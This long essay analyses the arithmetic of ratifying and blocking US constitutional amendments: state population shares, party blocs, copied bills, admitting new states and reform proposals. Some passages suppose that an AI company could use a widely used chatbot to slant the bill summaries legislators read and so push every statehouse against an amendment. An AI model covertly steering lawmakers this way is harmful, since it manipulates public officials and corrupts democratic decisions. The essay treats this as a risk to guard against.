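Voters may turn against a campaign once they notice who is behind it, as may have happened when AI industry money made Alex Bores famous. In *A Three-Point Plan for AI Regulation*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue that AI is a main force behind the economic disruption and political corruption that drove many people to vote in November 2026. This is an argument for regulation rather than a survey finding, but an amendment campaign linked to an AI company would probably meet organized opposition from the start.

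Legislators don't always find outside influence embarrassing. Reporters working with the Center for Public Integrity interviewed 44 state legislators who had sponsored or signed on to bills written by interest groups. Most of those who talked were open about where the bills came from. A faction could also work through local groups that residents already trust, but the backlash might be worse if the connection came out.

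A faction that blocks an amendment is harder to notice than one that tries to ratify it. Supporters must win votes in 38 state legislatures, and the press will pay more attention as the count approaches 38. But if opponents keep an amendment from reaching a vote, there may be no roll call to report and no obvious person to blame.

### Making the wins last

If states can't withdraw their ratifications, a short lead in AI could be enough for a faction to get an amendment ratified, because rivals who caught up later couldn't undo the ratifications it had already won.

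A blocker usually needs its advantage to last for the seven years until the deadline. Suppose a blocker holds 13 states, every other state has ratified, and each of the 13 has a 5% chance of ratifying at any annual session. If ratifications are permanent, the chance that none of the 13 ratifies in seven sessions is less than 1%. A blocker who starts with 25 states, each with the same 5% chance, succeeds about 98% of the time, because 12 of them can ratify without ending the block.

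A faction that has to keep blocking an amendment for a long time would do much better with a larger group of states than with the 13 cheapest, even if each additional state were harder to win. The easiest way to get a larger group is to have a political party on its side.

### Buying a veto that a party already has

Since each party can already block an amendment, a faction that agrees with either one gains little by buying a veto of its own.

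But Congress normally proposes an amendment only if both parties support it, and then neither may want to use its veto. Suppose Congress proposed an amendment restricting AI companies, and each state independently had a 90% chance of ratifying it. The amendment would fail about 0.1% of the time. If the companies could raise the chance of refusal from 10% to 60% in just 16 states, it would fail about 57% of the time.

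This is the best case for concentrating on a few states. But the companies' AI would have to turn 16 legislatures against an amendment that both parties support, and there is no experimental evidence that AI can do this.

### Are fifty separate decisions a safeguard?

If each of the 50 states independently has a 60% chance of ratifying an amendment, 30 ratify on average, and the chance that at least the required 38 do is only 1.3%. If all 50 always decide the same way, the chance of ratification is 60%.

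| Chance that each state ratifies | Chance of ratification if states decide independently | Chance of ratification if all states decide together |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.015% | 50% |
| 60% | 1.3% | 60% |
| 70% | 22% | 70% |
| 75% | 51% | 75% |
| 80% | 81% | 80% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 90% |

Independent decisions therefore make it hard to ratify an amendment with only moderate support, but they don't make it hard to block one. If each state has a 40% chance of refusing, the amendment fails 98.7% of the time, even if blockers do nothing. Independence makes ratification more likely only when each state is at least about 80% likely to ratify, because the states are then unlikely to all turn against the amendment at once.

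Even a little dependence between states weakens the safeguard. If all 50 states made the same decision one time in ten and decided independently the rest of the time, an amendment with a 60% chance in each state would be ratified 7.2% of the time instead of 1.3%.

A small change that affects every state also matters, even if the states decide independently. Raising each state's chance of ratifying from 60% to 70% makes ratification about 17 times as likely. Lowering it from 80% to 70% raises the chance that the amendment fails from 19% to 78%.

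*Constitutional Amendment Rules* (Dixon and Holden, 2011) describes a similar effect within a single legislature, called the denominator problem. If every member votes by coin toss and an amendment needs two thirds of the votes, it passes 50% of the time with three members, 34% with six, 19% with 12, 8% with 24 and less than 1% with 100. Adding states has made ratification under Article V harder in the same way. If each state voted by coin toss, the 13 original states would have ratified an amendment 4.6% of the time, about 300 times as often as 50 states would.

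They tested the idea on 41 state constitutions, using the number of amendments each state adopted per year. States with larger lower houses amended their constitutions less often. An increase of one standard deviation in house size, about 73 members, was associated with 14.6% fewer amendments than average. The effect disappeared where legislatures can approve amendments by a simple majority. That fits the coin-toss explanation, because the chance of a simple majority stays close to one half no matter how many members toss a coin.

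This is only indirect evidence about Article V, because the study measured the size of a legislative chamber, not the number of legislatures that must agree. The coin-toss explanation assumes that members decide at least partly independently, and Dixon and Holden acknowledge that party discipline can greatly affect how hard a constitution is to amend.

### Parties make states move together

State legislatures increasingly follow their parties. DellaVigna and Kim found that until about 2000, the best predictor of whether a state would adopt a policy was whether nearby states had adopted it. Since then, the best predictor has been whether states controlled by the same party had adopted it.

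On a common scale, the coefficients for similarity between states in the 2010s were 0.64 for party control, 0.48 for presidential voting, 0.42 for geography and 0.20 for demographics and economics. The party control figure applies to states where one party held the governorship and both legislative chambers. In states with divided government, adoption by other divided states did not predict a state's own adoption.

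These figures don't prove that parties cause the pattern, because a lobbyist working in several states could also get them to adopt the same law. There is stronger evidence for the parties' role in what happened when one party took full control of a previously divided state. The state became more likely to pass laws that the party favored, but no more likely to pass bipartisan ones.

New policies also spread faster than they used to. A larger share now reaches 11 to 20 states within ten years, but the share that reaches more than 20 hasn't grown. An amendment that spread the same way would stop far short of the 38 states needed to ratify it. If 20 states ratified it, 30 would not have, and only 13 are needed to block it.

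Neither party controls enough legislatures to ratify an amendment alone, so if each party's legislatures voted as a bloc, ratification would need both blocs. If each party independently had a 60% chance of supporting an amendment, the amendment would have a 36% chance of ratification. If each party opposed whatever the other supported, no amendment would be ratified.

### Copied bills

Interest groups can put the same text before many legislatures. In a two-year investigation, reporters from the Center for Public Integrity, USA Today and the Arizona Republic found at least 10,000 bills, introduced over eight years, that were copied almost entirely from model bills written by interest groups. More than 2,100 of them became law, according to the Star Tribune's *Too many state legislatures are guilty of 'copy/paste/legislate'* (2019).

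Telemedicine laws show how one group can influence many states. *How Do Regulations and Technology Affect Service Allocation and Market Structure?* (2024) examines "parity" laws, which require insurers to treat remote care like in-person care. It reports that 41% of the states with such laws for private insurers use the same phrase. The American Telemedicine Association had circulated model wording and published an annual report card grading every state, which drove much of the legislation.

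State agencies also copy text. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) finds the same passages in West Virginia's and Utah's guidance on AI in schools and in a template from TeachAI.

Nearly four fifths of the copied bills failed, so copying is stronger evidence that a group can get a proposal introduced than that it can get one passed. Copying would also help less with ratification, because every legislature already considers the same text. An annual report card could be more useful to a faction, because it puts pressure on every state at once.

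### The same AI in every statehouse

Legislatures have recently begun to rely on the same AI systems. The share of legislative staff who use AI in their work rose from 20% in 2024 to 44% in 2025, according to Pluribus News (2025). The newsletter State of the Art reports that staff most often use ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot.

Legislators use AI chatbots too. Startland News' *Kansas lawmakers tasking AI chatbots in the Statehouse* (2026) found members of both parties using them, some to summarize bills before a vote. Most of the 40 Ohio legislators who answered a poll use AI in their legislative work, according to Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026). In a survey reported in Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026), 27% of federal policymakers and senior staff said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% a year earlier.

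If legislators in many states ask the same chatbot to summarize an amendment, they may all get the same slant or miss the same objection. Existing checks might not catch this. South Dakota's legislative staff, for example, review every bill for conflicts with state law, but not for bias in what a member has read about a federal amendment.

A company that runs a popular chatbot could use it to push every legislature slightly in the same direction. It wouldn't need to target the states that are easiest to win, and a shift of a few percentage points in every state could matter more than winning several small states.

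This is less likely because none of these surveys measured whether AI changed anyone's vote, and because legislators don't all use the same system. In South Dakota alone, legislators told Hult they used Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini.

### Wasted votes in a stronghold

Counting by state also limits how much a faction can gain where its support is strongest. Egorov and Sonin make this argument about fraud in presidential elections. A party can steal votes most easily where its own supporters run the government, but under the Electoral College, extra votes don't help in a state the party already wins. It has to steal them in closely divided states, where its opponents also hold office and can stop it.

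One of their examples has three equally large states. Party R normally gets 30% of the vote in the first, 50% in the second and 70% in the third, but this year it gets six percentage points less in each and loses the election. If the election goes to whoever wins the most states, Party R has to switch 6% of the votes in the second state to win. If it goes to the winner of the national popular vote, Party R could instead switch 18% of the votes in the third state, where it is strongest.

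An attempt to switch a vote requires three randomly chosen people who all support the party, and then succeeds 70% of the time. In the middle state, where 44% support the party, it can switch 0.7 × 0.44³, or 5.96%, of the votes, just short of the 6% it needs. In its stronghold, where 64% support it, it can switch 18.35%, just over the 18% it needs. The party can therefore steal the popular vote but not the election by states.

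Lobbying is legal, unlike fraud, but the comparison is still useful if legislators are also easier to persuade where a faction already has allies. A faction based in California could win over every legislator there and still have only one of the 38 states it needs to ratify an amendment.

A party in the model is limited by its money and by its opportunities to switch votes where they count. Counting by state makes fraud cheaper because fewer votes have to change, but those votes are harder to get. Counting by state therefore protects best against a party with plenty of money and few opportunities, while a national popular vote protects better against one with many opportunities and little money.

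Cheaper persuasion lets an AI-advantaged faction reach more people, but a legislature firmly opposed to its amendment may still refuse to ratify it. A small campaign for an obscure amendment with little opposition could succeed by choosing its states well.

The three-quarters rule widens the gap in difficulty between ratifying an amendment and blocking it. Suppose support ranges evenly from 25% in the most hostile state to 75% in the friendliest. Ratification takes 38 states, so supporters must win the 38th friendliest, where only 37% agree with them. Blockers need 13 states, and the hardest for them to win is that same state, where 63% are already on their side. Greater differences of opinion among the states make ratifying harder and blocking easier.

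Egorov and Sonin acknowledge that they have no good way to test their theory, because few countries elect a powerful executive other than by popular vote. Fraud in American presidential elections is rare, as they would expect, but there could be other reasons for that.

### Should anyone publish the arithmetic?

Suber worried that his calculations might help people abuse the rules, because they would show strategists for causes popular in small states how much power they had. He had what he called "a little crisis of conscience" before publishing them in 1987, and felt the same when he prepared the online edition in 1999. He feared helping both "strategists for antidemocratic causes and antidemocratic strategists for good causes".

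He published anyway, reasoning that nobody could hide the truth forever and that people who wanted a fairer system needed to understand it too. Otherwise, small states could use their power, confident that their opponents didn't know about it.

His decision looks right. The populations are public, and Patrick Henry had already made the same kind of calculation in 1788. A list of the smallest states also gives a strategist little help, because it doesn't show which legislators are undecided, which chambers a party controls or what opponents will spend. A faction that won only the 13 smallest states would also have a fragile veto.

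Suber didn't think publishing was enough, though. He thought giving strategists the figures was justified only by using the same figures to work for a change to Article V.

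## Adding states, moving people and changing the threshold

Congress can change the minimum shares of Americans needed to ratify or block an amendment by admitting new states, which takes only an ordinary law. People can also change these shares by moving between states. Changing the three-quarters rule itself takes a constitutional amendment.

### What a new state does

Article IV of the Constitution lets Congress admit new states. Congress does this by passing a federal law, as Legislative Procedure's *The Procedures for Adding States to the Union* (2020) explains. The law needs only a simple majority in each chamber, subject to the President's veto. Forming a state out of an existing one also requires the existing state's consent.

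The table applies the usual method to the Census Bureau's July 2025 estimates, counting Puerto Rico in the national total in the rows where it is a state. The last row also uses 2020 census figures for the four small territories (Guam, the US Virgin Islands, American Samoa and the Northern Mariana Islands), which together had about 340,000 people.

| New states | Total | Needed to ratify | Minimum ratifying share | Needed to block | Minimum blocking share |
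|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 38 | 40.3% | 13 | 4.4% |
| District of Columbia | 51 | 39 | 40.5% | 13 | 4.0% |
| Puerto Rico | 51 | 39 | 40.9% | 13 | 4.4% |
| Both | 52 | 39 | 38.8% | 14 | 4.6% |
| Both and the four small territories | 56 | 42 | 36.6% | 15 | 3.2% |

Suber says it would take 15 states to block an amendment if there were 52, but this is a slip. Blocking takes more than a quarter of the states, and a quarter of 52 is 13, so 14 would be enough.

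The order of admission matters more than you would expect from the shares. If the District became the 51st state, an amendment's supporters who won it would need 38 of the other 50 states, as they do now. Supporters who lost it would need 39. Admitting the District alone could therefore make an amendment harder to ratify but never easier. Admitting a 52nd state after that could make ratification easier but never harder, because the number needed would stay at 39 while there would be one more state to win. Of every four admissions, three raise the number needed to ratify and one raises the number needed to block.

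Democrats' victories in November 2026 have revived the campaign for DC statehood. *Election Shakeup Revives D.C.'s Fight for Statehood* (Brown, 2026) describes advocates' hopes for the new Congress, which the District's incoming delegate shares, according to *First new DC delegate since 1991 hopes that Democratic victories mean statehood* (Fields). Advocates also cite President Trump's deployment of National Guard troops in the city, according to *Midterms May Have Cleared Path to DC Statehood* (Fulton, 2026). But Trump can veto an admission until January 2029, and overriding him would take two thirds of each chamber. Senate Republicans could also filibuster, although a determined Democratic majority has ways around that, according to *Statehood, Partisanship, and the Constitution* (The Constitutionalist, 2021).

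### Nevada and the Dakotas

Parties have often admitted states for their votes. Before the Civil War, Congress tried to keep slave and free states in balance. *Admission of New States* lists some of the pairs it admitted, such as Indiana in 1816 and Mississippi in 1817. The balance mattered in the Senate, but slaveholders didn't need it to stop amendments. The 15 slave states of 1860 were enough to block any amendment until the country had 60 states.

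Nevada is the clearest case of a state admitted partly to help pass a constitutional amendment. Lincoln proclaimed it a state on 31 October 1864, eight days before the presidential election. According to *Democracy's Forgotten Possessions* (Ebiner, 2023), Nevada had fewer than 40,000 residents, and Congress was in such a hurry that it gave up its right to inspect the new state's constitution. Republicans wanted Nevada's electoral votes and its support in Congress for the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery.

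The House passed the Thirteenth Amendment in January 1865 by 119 to 56. KNPR's *One Hundred Fifty Years* (2014) points out that it would have failed if three members had switched sides. Nevada's only member voted for it, but it would have passed without him by 118 to 56, with 116 votes needed.

Nevada helped more with ratification. It was the 36th state, counting the Confederate ones. Ratification took 27 states whether there were 35 or 36, so Nevada added a vote in favor without raising the number needed. Georgia completed the Thirteenth Amendment's ratification on 6 December 1865. Without Nevada, Oregon would have completed it only two days later.

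Dividing a territory has had a more lasting effect. In the 1880s Democrats in Congress delayed statehood for Dakota because its southern part was strongly Republican. After Republicans won the 1888 elections, they insisted on splitting it into two states and threatened to block statehood for every other territory until Democrats agreed. Both Dakotas are now among the 13 least populous states. If Dakota had been admitted as one state, there would be 49 states and blocking an amendment would still take 13, but Idaho would join the 13 smallest and the minimum blocking share would be 5.0% instead of 4.4%. The minimum ratifying share would be the same, because the people now in the 38 smallest states would live in 37.

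A state that joins with few people may not stay small. Nevada now has 3.3 million people, more than 19 other states.

### 127 new states

*Pack the Union*, an unsigned student note in the Harvard Law Review (2020), proposed using new states to rewrite Article V. Congress would shrink the District of Columbia to a few federal buildings and admit its 127 neighborhoods as separate states. Their votes would help pass four amendments. Three would transfer the Senate's powers to a body based on population, enlarge the House, and replace the Electoral College with a popular vote. The fourth would require the states that ratify an amendment to represent most Americans, which would stop opponents from using new states in the same way.

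The idea wasn't new. *A serious proposal to exploit the loophole in the U.S. Constitution* (The Universe of Discourse, 2020) notes that its writer had described a similar scheme in 2007 as an impractical way to make the country a dictatorship.

If the 127 neighborhoods became states, there would be 177 states and ratification would take 133, so the neighborhoods would need only six existing states to join them. If those were the six smallest, the ratifying states would hold 1.6% of US residents. Blocking an amendment would take 45 states, and 45 neighborhoods with less than 0.1% of US residents could do it.

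The House would be the main obstacle. Each neighborhood would add two senators but only one representative, so 127 new states would bring the House to 562 members, and a two-thirds vote would take 375. The party behind the plan would need 248 of the existing 435 seats. With a bare majority of 218, it would have to create 216 states. The note's minimum of 96 states is based on the size of the Democratic majority when the party last controlled the whole federal government, and it is correct for a party with 258 House seats.

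The note defends the plan partly by comparing it to the admission of Nevada, whose population it gives as 6,857. That figure comes from the 1860 census. Ebiner cites a count of 11,659 votes on statehood in 1864, so Nevada must have grown a good deal by then. Washingtonian's *Harvard Law Review Article Advocates Turning DC's Neighborhoods Into 127 States* (2020) accepted the comparison but treated the proposal as a curiosity.

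Precedent is a weak defense because Congress has never admitted states on this scale. Hills (2021), in *The Unwritten Constitution for Admitting States*, argues that durable rules on admission come more from understandings shared by both parties than from the Constitution's text. On that view, the expectation that the other party would retaliate the same way protects Article V from packing, but a party that expected to keep power might ignore that risk.

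### Moving people

The Free State Project is the best-known attempt to win a state by moving there. Jason Sorens, then a graduate student at Yale, proposed in 2001 that 20,000 libertarians settle in one small state, and members chose New Hampshire in 2003. The project reached 20,000 pledges in 2016, but only a few thousand people have moved.

Those few thousand have had more influence than their numbers suggest. Some won seats in the 400-member House, and one, Jason Osborne, became its majority leader. But Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, so after 25 years the movement still does not securely control one legislature. All 20,000 would have made up only 1.4% of the state's residents, or about 830 people in each Senate district. That might have been enough to decide close races, but not to hold seats against a large swing. The settlers mainly wanted to change New Hampshire's own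 laws, and if they had fully succeeded, they would have controlled only one of the 13 states needed to block an amendment.

A political party has far more supporters who could move. In 2024 Kamala Harris won California by about 3.2 million votes, while Donald Trump won seven of the 13 least populous states by about 1.1 million votes combined. In principle, about a third of Harris's surplus voters in California could have flipped all seven states by moving there.

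Democrats can already block an amendment, and moving a million people to win those seven states wouldn't let them ratify one. Adding the seven to the 19 states that Harris won makes 26, still 12 short of the 38 needed. The movers would also have to find jobs and houses and stay for years. Persuading voters where they already live may be difficult, but it wouldn't require anyone to move.

### Counting people instead of states

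Suber's first remedy, in 1987, was a national referendum. It would have to replace ratification by the states, because a group that could still choose the old method would keep the advantages that method gives it. He suggested requiring approval by either 67% of eligible voters or 75% of those who voted. The first option would hardly ever matter, because it is easier to meet than the second only when turnout exceeds 89%.

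Suber also suggested requiring 75% of the vote nationwide and 51% in each of three quarters of the states. He thought this would leave small states a veto but not what he called a superminority veto, one held by states with under a quarter of the people. They would still have a superminority veto, because opponents could block an amendment by holding the yes vote below 51% in the 13 smallest states. That would take only about 2.2% of the country's voters if turnout is equal.

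By 1999 Suber had changed his mind about referendums. He wanted state legislatures to keep the decision, but with their votes weighted by population. Legislators had failed to stop Prohibition, he wrote, but had so far prevented amendments to ban flag burning and most abortions. His examples reflect his politics, but the argument for a second layer of judgment doesn't depend on them.

If ratification required approval by states with 75% of the population, the 20 largest states could ratify an amendment. California, Texas and Florida, which have 27.7% of the population, could block one.

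Liberal Currents' *Fixing Article V* also suggests counting the population of the ratifying states, without naming a percentage. Its other acceptable options are a referendum or a two-thirds vote in a Congress whose Senate no longer favored small states. Its main criticism is that Article V gives citizens unequal power. On that view, an equally demanding rule would be much less objectionable if it treated everyone the same.

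Other reformers mainly want to make amendments easier to pass. In the National Constitution Center's *Amendment Reform in America and Abroad* (2023), Judge Jeffrey Sutton proposes lowering the ratification threshold to two thirds of the states. The Equal Rights Amendment would have passed under that rule, since 35 states ratified it and 34 would have been enough. But the 34 smallest states hold only 31.5% of US residents, so the change would let an even smaller minority ratify. The smallest share of residents whose states could block an amendment would rise from 4.4% to 7.4%.

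In the early 1960s, the Council of State Governments backed an amendment that would have let two thirds of the state legislatures propose amendments by adopting identical text, with no vote in Congress or a convention. Black (1963), in *The Proposed Amendment of Article V*, called it "a threatened disaster". The plan would have let the 38 smallest states both propose and ratify an amendment without the House votes they now need from larger states.

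### Requiring both, or either

A double majority requires both enough states and enough people to agree. If ratification took 38 states that together held a majority of the population, the 38 smallest would no longer be enough. They would need to be joined by states with about 33 million more people, either California or at least two other large states, such as Florida and New York. But the 13 smallest could still block an amendment, because ratification would still need 38 states.

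Suppose instead that an amendment passed with either 38 states or states holding 75% of the population. The 38 least populous states could still ratify one. Opponents would have to block both routes, so they would need at least 13 states that together hold more than a quarter of the population.

| Rule | Minimum ratifying share | Minimum blocking share |
|---|---|---|
| 38 states (the present rule) | 40.3% | 4.4% |
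| 34 states | 31.5% | 7.4% |
| 38 states and a majority of the people | just over 50% | 4.4% |
| 38 states, or states with 75% of the people | 40.3% | just over 25% |
| States with 75% of the people | 75% | just over 25% |
| 26 states and a majority of the people | just over 50% | 16.1% |

Adding a requirement to the present rule can never make blocking an amendment harder, and adding another way to ratify can never make ratifying harder. Raising both the minimum share of Americans needed to block and the minimum needed to ratify requires changing the 38-state requirement itself, as in the last two rows.

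The smallest share of Americans that can ratify and the smallest share that can block can't add up to much more than 100%. If one state changes sides in a group that is barely large enough to ratify, that state and all the states outside the group can block. The two minimums add up to about 100% when states' votes are proportional to population, but to only 44.7% under Article V.

### Double majorities abroad

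Australia changes its constitution by referendum. A proposal needs a majority of voters nationwide and a majority in at least four of the six states, so three states can block it. The three smallest, Tasmania, South Australia and Western Australia, have about 20% of the country's people. Since a bare majority in each is enough, about 10% of voters could block a change.

To amend its constitution, Switzerland requires a majority of voters and a majority of the cantons, its equivalent of states. Twenty cantons have one vote each and six have half a vote, for a total of 23. A tie fails, so 11½ votes can block an amendment. The least populous combination of cantons with that many votes contains about 17% of the population, so about 9% of voters could block an amendment if each canton divided almost evenly.

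Canada's usual rule is closer to the first double majority in the table. It requires approval from seven of the ten provinces, which together must have at least half the population. The four smallest provinces, with between 6% and 7% of the people, can block an amendment.

Blocking an amendment takes a much larger share of the population in Australia and Switzerland than in the United States, mainly because those countries require approval from only a majority of their states or cantons, not three quarters. Under a majority rule, the United States would need 26 states to ratify, and the 25 needed to block would hold at least 16.1% of residents. That is close to the Swiss figure, even though the population is distributed very differently among states than among cantons.

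These vetoes sometimes decide the result. In 1977, 62% of Australian voters supported holding elections for both houses of parliament at the same time, but the proposal failed because three states voted no. In 2020, a Swiss proposal to make companies liable for abuses abroad won 50.7% of the vote but failed because most cantons rejected it. Still, only five of Australia's 37 failed proposals had a national majority, so the other 32 would have failed even without any requirement about states.

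At the National Constitution Center, the law professor Rosalind Dixon called Article V exceptionally rigid by world standards. She also had reservations about the Swiss system, which she compared to California's because voters can propose amendments themselves and have approved some strange ones. A double majority restrains small regional majorities, but it doesn't guarantee wise amendments.

### The case for equal states

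Defenders of Article V justify equal votes for states by arguing that the Constitution is an agreement among the peoples of separate states, and that changing it needs the consent of the parties. In a 1995 dissent joined by three other justices, Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the Constitution's authority rests on the consent of the people of each state, not the consent of "the undifferentiated people of the Nation as a whole." On this account, each state's people also agreed, by joining, to accept amendments they had refused to ratify. A state therefore gives up a good deal under Article V, since it no longer has the veto that Rhode Island had under the Articles of Confederation.

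Monaghan (1996), in *We the People[s], Original Understanding, and Constitutional Amendment*, argues that restraining national majorities was part of the design. He cites Madison's warning in *The Federalist 43* against making the Constitution too easy to change.

A defender can also reply to Suber's New California example that if three quarters of Americans lived in one state, a national vote would let that state rewrite the terms on which the others belong to the country. Requiring agreement in many places protects people who would have to live under a distant majority's rules. *Federalism and Equal Citizenship*, which argues for DC statehood, also lists opportunities for minorities to govern and respect for local preferences among the benefits of federalism.

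*Pack the Union* replies with a question James Wilson asked in 1787, whether the government was for men or for "the imaginary beings called states". It argues that states have no interests apart from those of their residents, and that large states have too little in common to combine against small ones. The second point also helps the other side, since small states have little in common too.

The argument from consent is also weaker for states that Congress created for partisan reasons. Republicans decided to make North Dakota a state without consulting its residents as a separate people. But equal standing for new states is a long-settled principle, and it would be hard now to determine which states were created only for partisan reasons.

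The federalist case is much stronger for blocking than for ratifying. Caution, consent and protection from distant majorities are reasons to let a minority refuse a change, but not to let two fifths of the people impose one on the rest. A federalist could therefore accept a rule requiring approval by both 38 states and a majority of the people, since every state would keep its vote.

### Making concentrated effort less rewarding

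Whether a rule discourages a faction from concentrating on the states that are easiest to win depends on what the faction must spend its resources on. If winning a state takes resources in proportion to its population, weighting votes by population removes the advantage of targeting small states, because a state with a tenth of another's population takes a tenth of the resources to win and has a tenth of the voting weight. Under weighted votes, blocking an amendment would require winning states with more than 85 million people instead of 15 million.

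Weighted votes would make it much easier for the faction to block an amendment by lobbying legislators. It would need only half the senators in California (20) and Florida (20) and a majority in Texas (16), for a total of 56 state senators, compared with 183 today.

Weighting would also do little to help supporters against a rich opponent. If supporters made offers in proportion to population, an opponent would have to win back more than a quarter of the total, so supporters would have to spend about four times what the opponent was willing to spend. This is slightly more than the present 3.85 times.

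In a national referendum, a faction couldn't lobby legislators or target small states. But every vote it won in its strongholds would count toward the total, and a company whose chatbot can shift opinion slightly everywhere at once would benefit. Legislatures may be better protection against a faction that can persuade large numbers of people at little expense.

Requiring approval from 38 states and half the people would stop a faction from ratifying an amendment with cheap states alone, whether it lobbied or advertised, but it would not make blocking harder. Requiring 26 states and half the people would make blocking about four times as expensive if costs follow population, and nearly twice as expensive if every state costs the same, since opponents would need 25 states instead of 13. However, it would also let amendments pass with much less agreement than they need now, which is a major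 drawback to accept just to make blocking more expensive.

### Changing Article V through Article V

Under the present rule, 38 states would have to approve any of these alternatives. The philosopher Alf Ross argued that an amending clause can't logically be used to amend itself. Suber answered that logic doesn't settle what is legal, and that 48 states had used their constitutions' amending clauses to change those same clauses without challenge.

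Some reformers have tried to avoid the problem. In 1869 Senator Garrett Davis of Kentucky proposed ratification by referendum, and wrote his proposal so that it could be ratified the same way. The law professor Akhil Amar argues that a national majority may amend the Constitution without Article V, because the people never gave up their right to change their government. *Fixing Article V* treats this argument favorably and suggests that Congress could organize the vote, though Congress would have no legal authority to do so. Monaghan calls Amar's claim historically groundless, since the Constitution never lets the people make law directly. Even supporters have to worry that the losing side wouldn't accept the result. *Fixing Article V* acknowledges that there is no agreed rule for deciding which amendments of this kind are valid.

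An amendment to weight states' votes by population would be hard to ratify under Article V. Only 17 states have more people than the average state, so the other 33 would lose influence. Ratification requires 38 states, so at least 21 of those 33 would have to vote to reduce their own influence.

Requiring a majority of the people in addition to 38 states has a better chance of being adopted, because it is the reform small states are most likely to accept. They would keep their 4.4% veto and give up only the power to ratify without a majority of the people, which they have never used.
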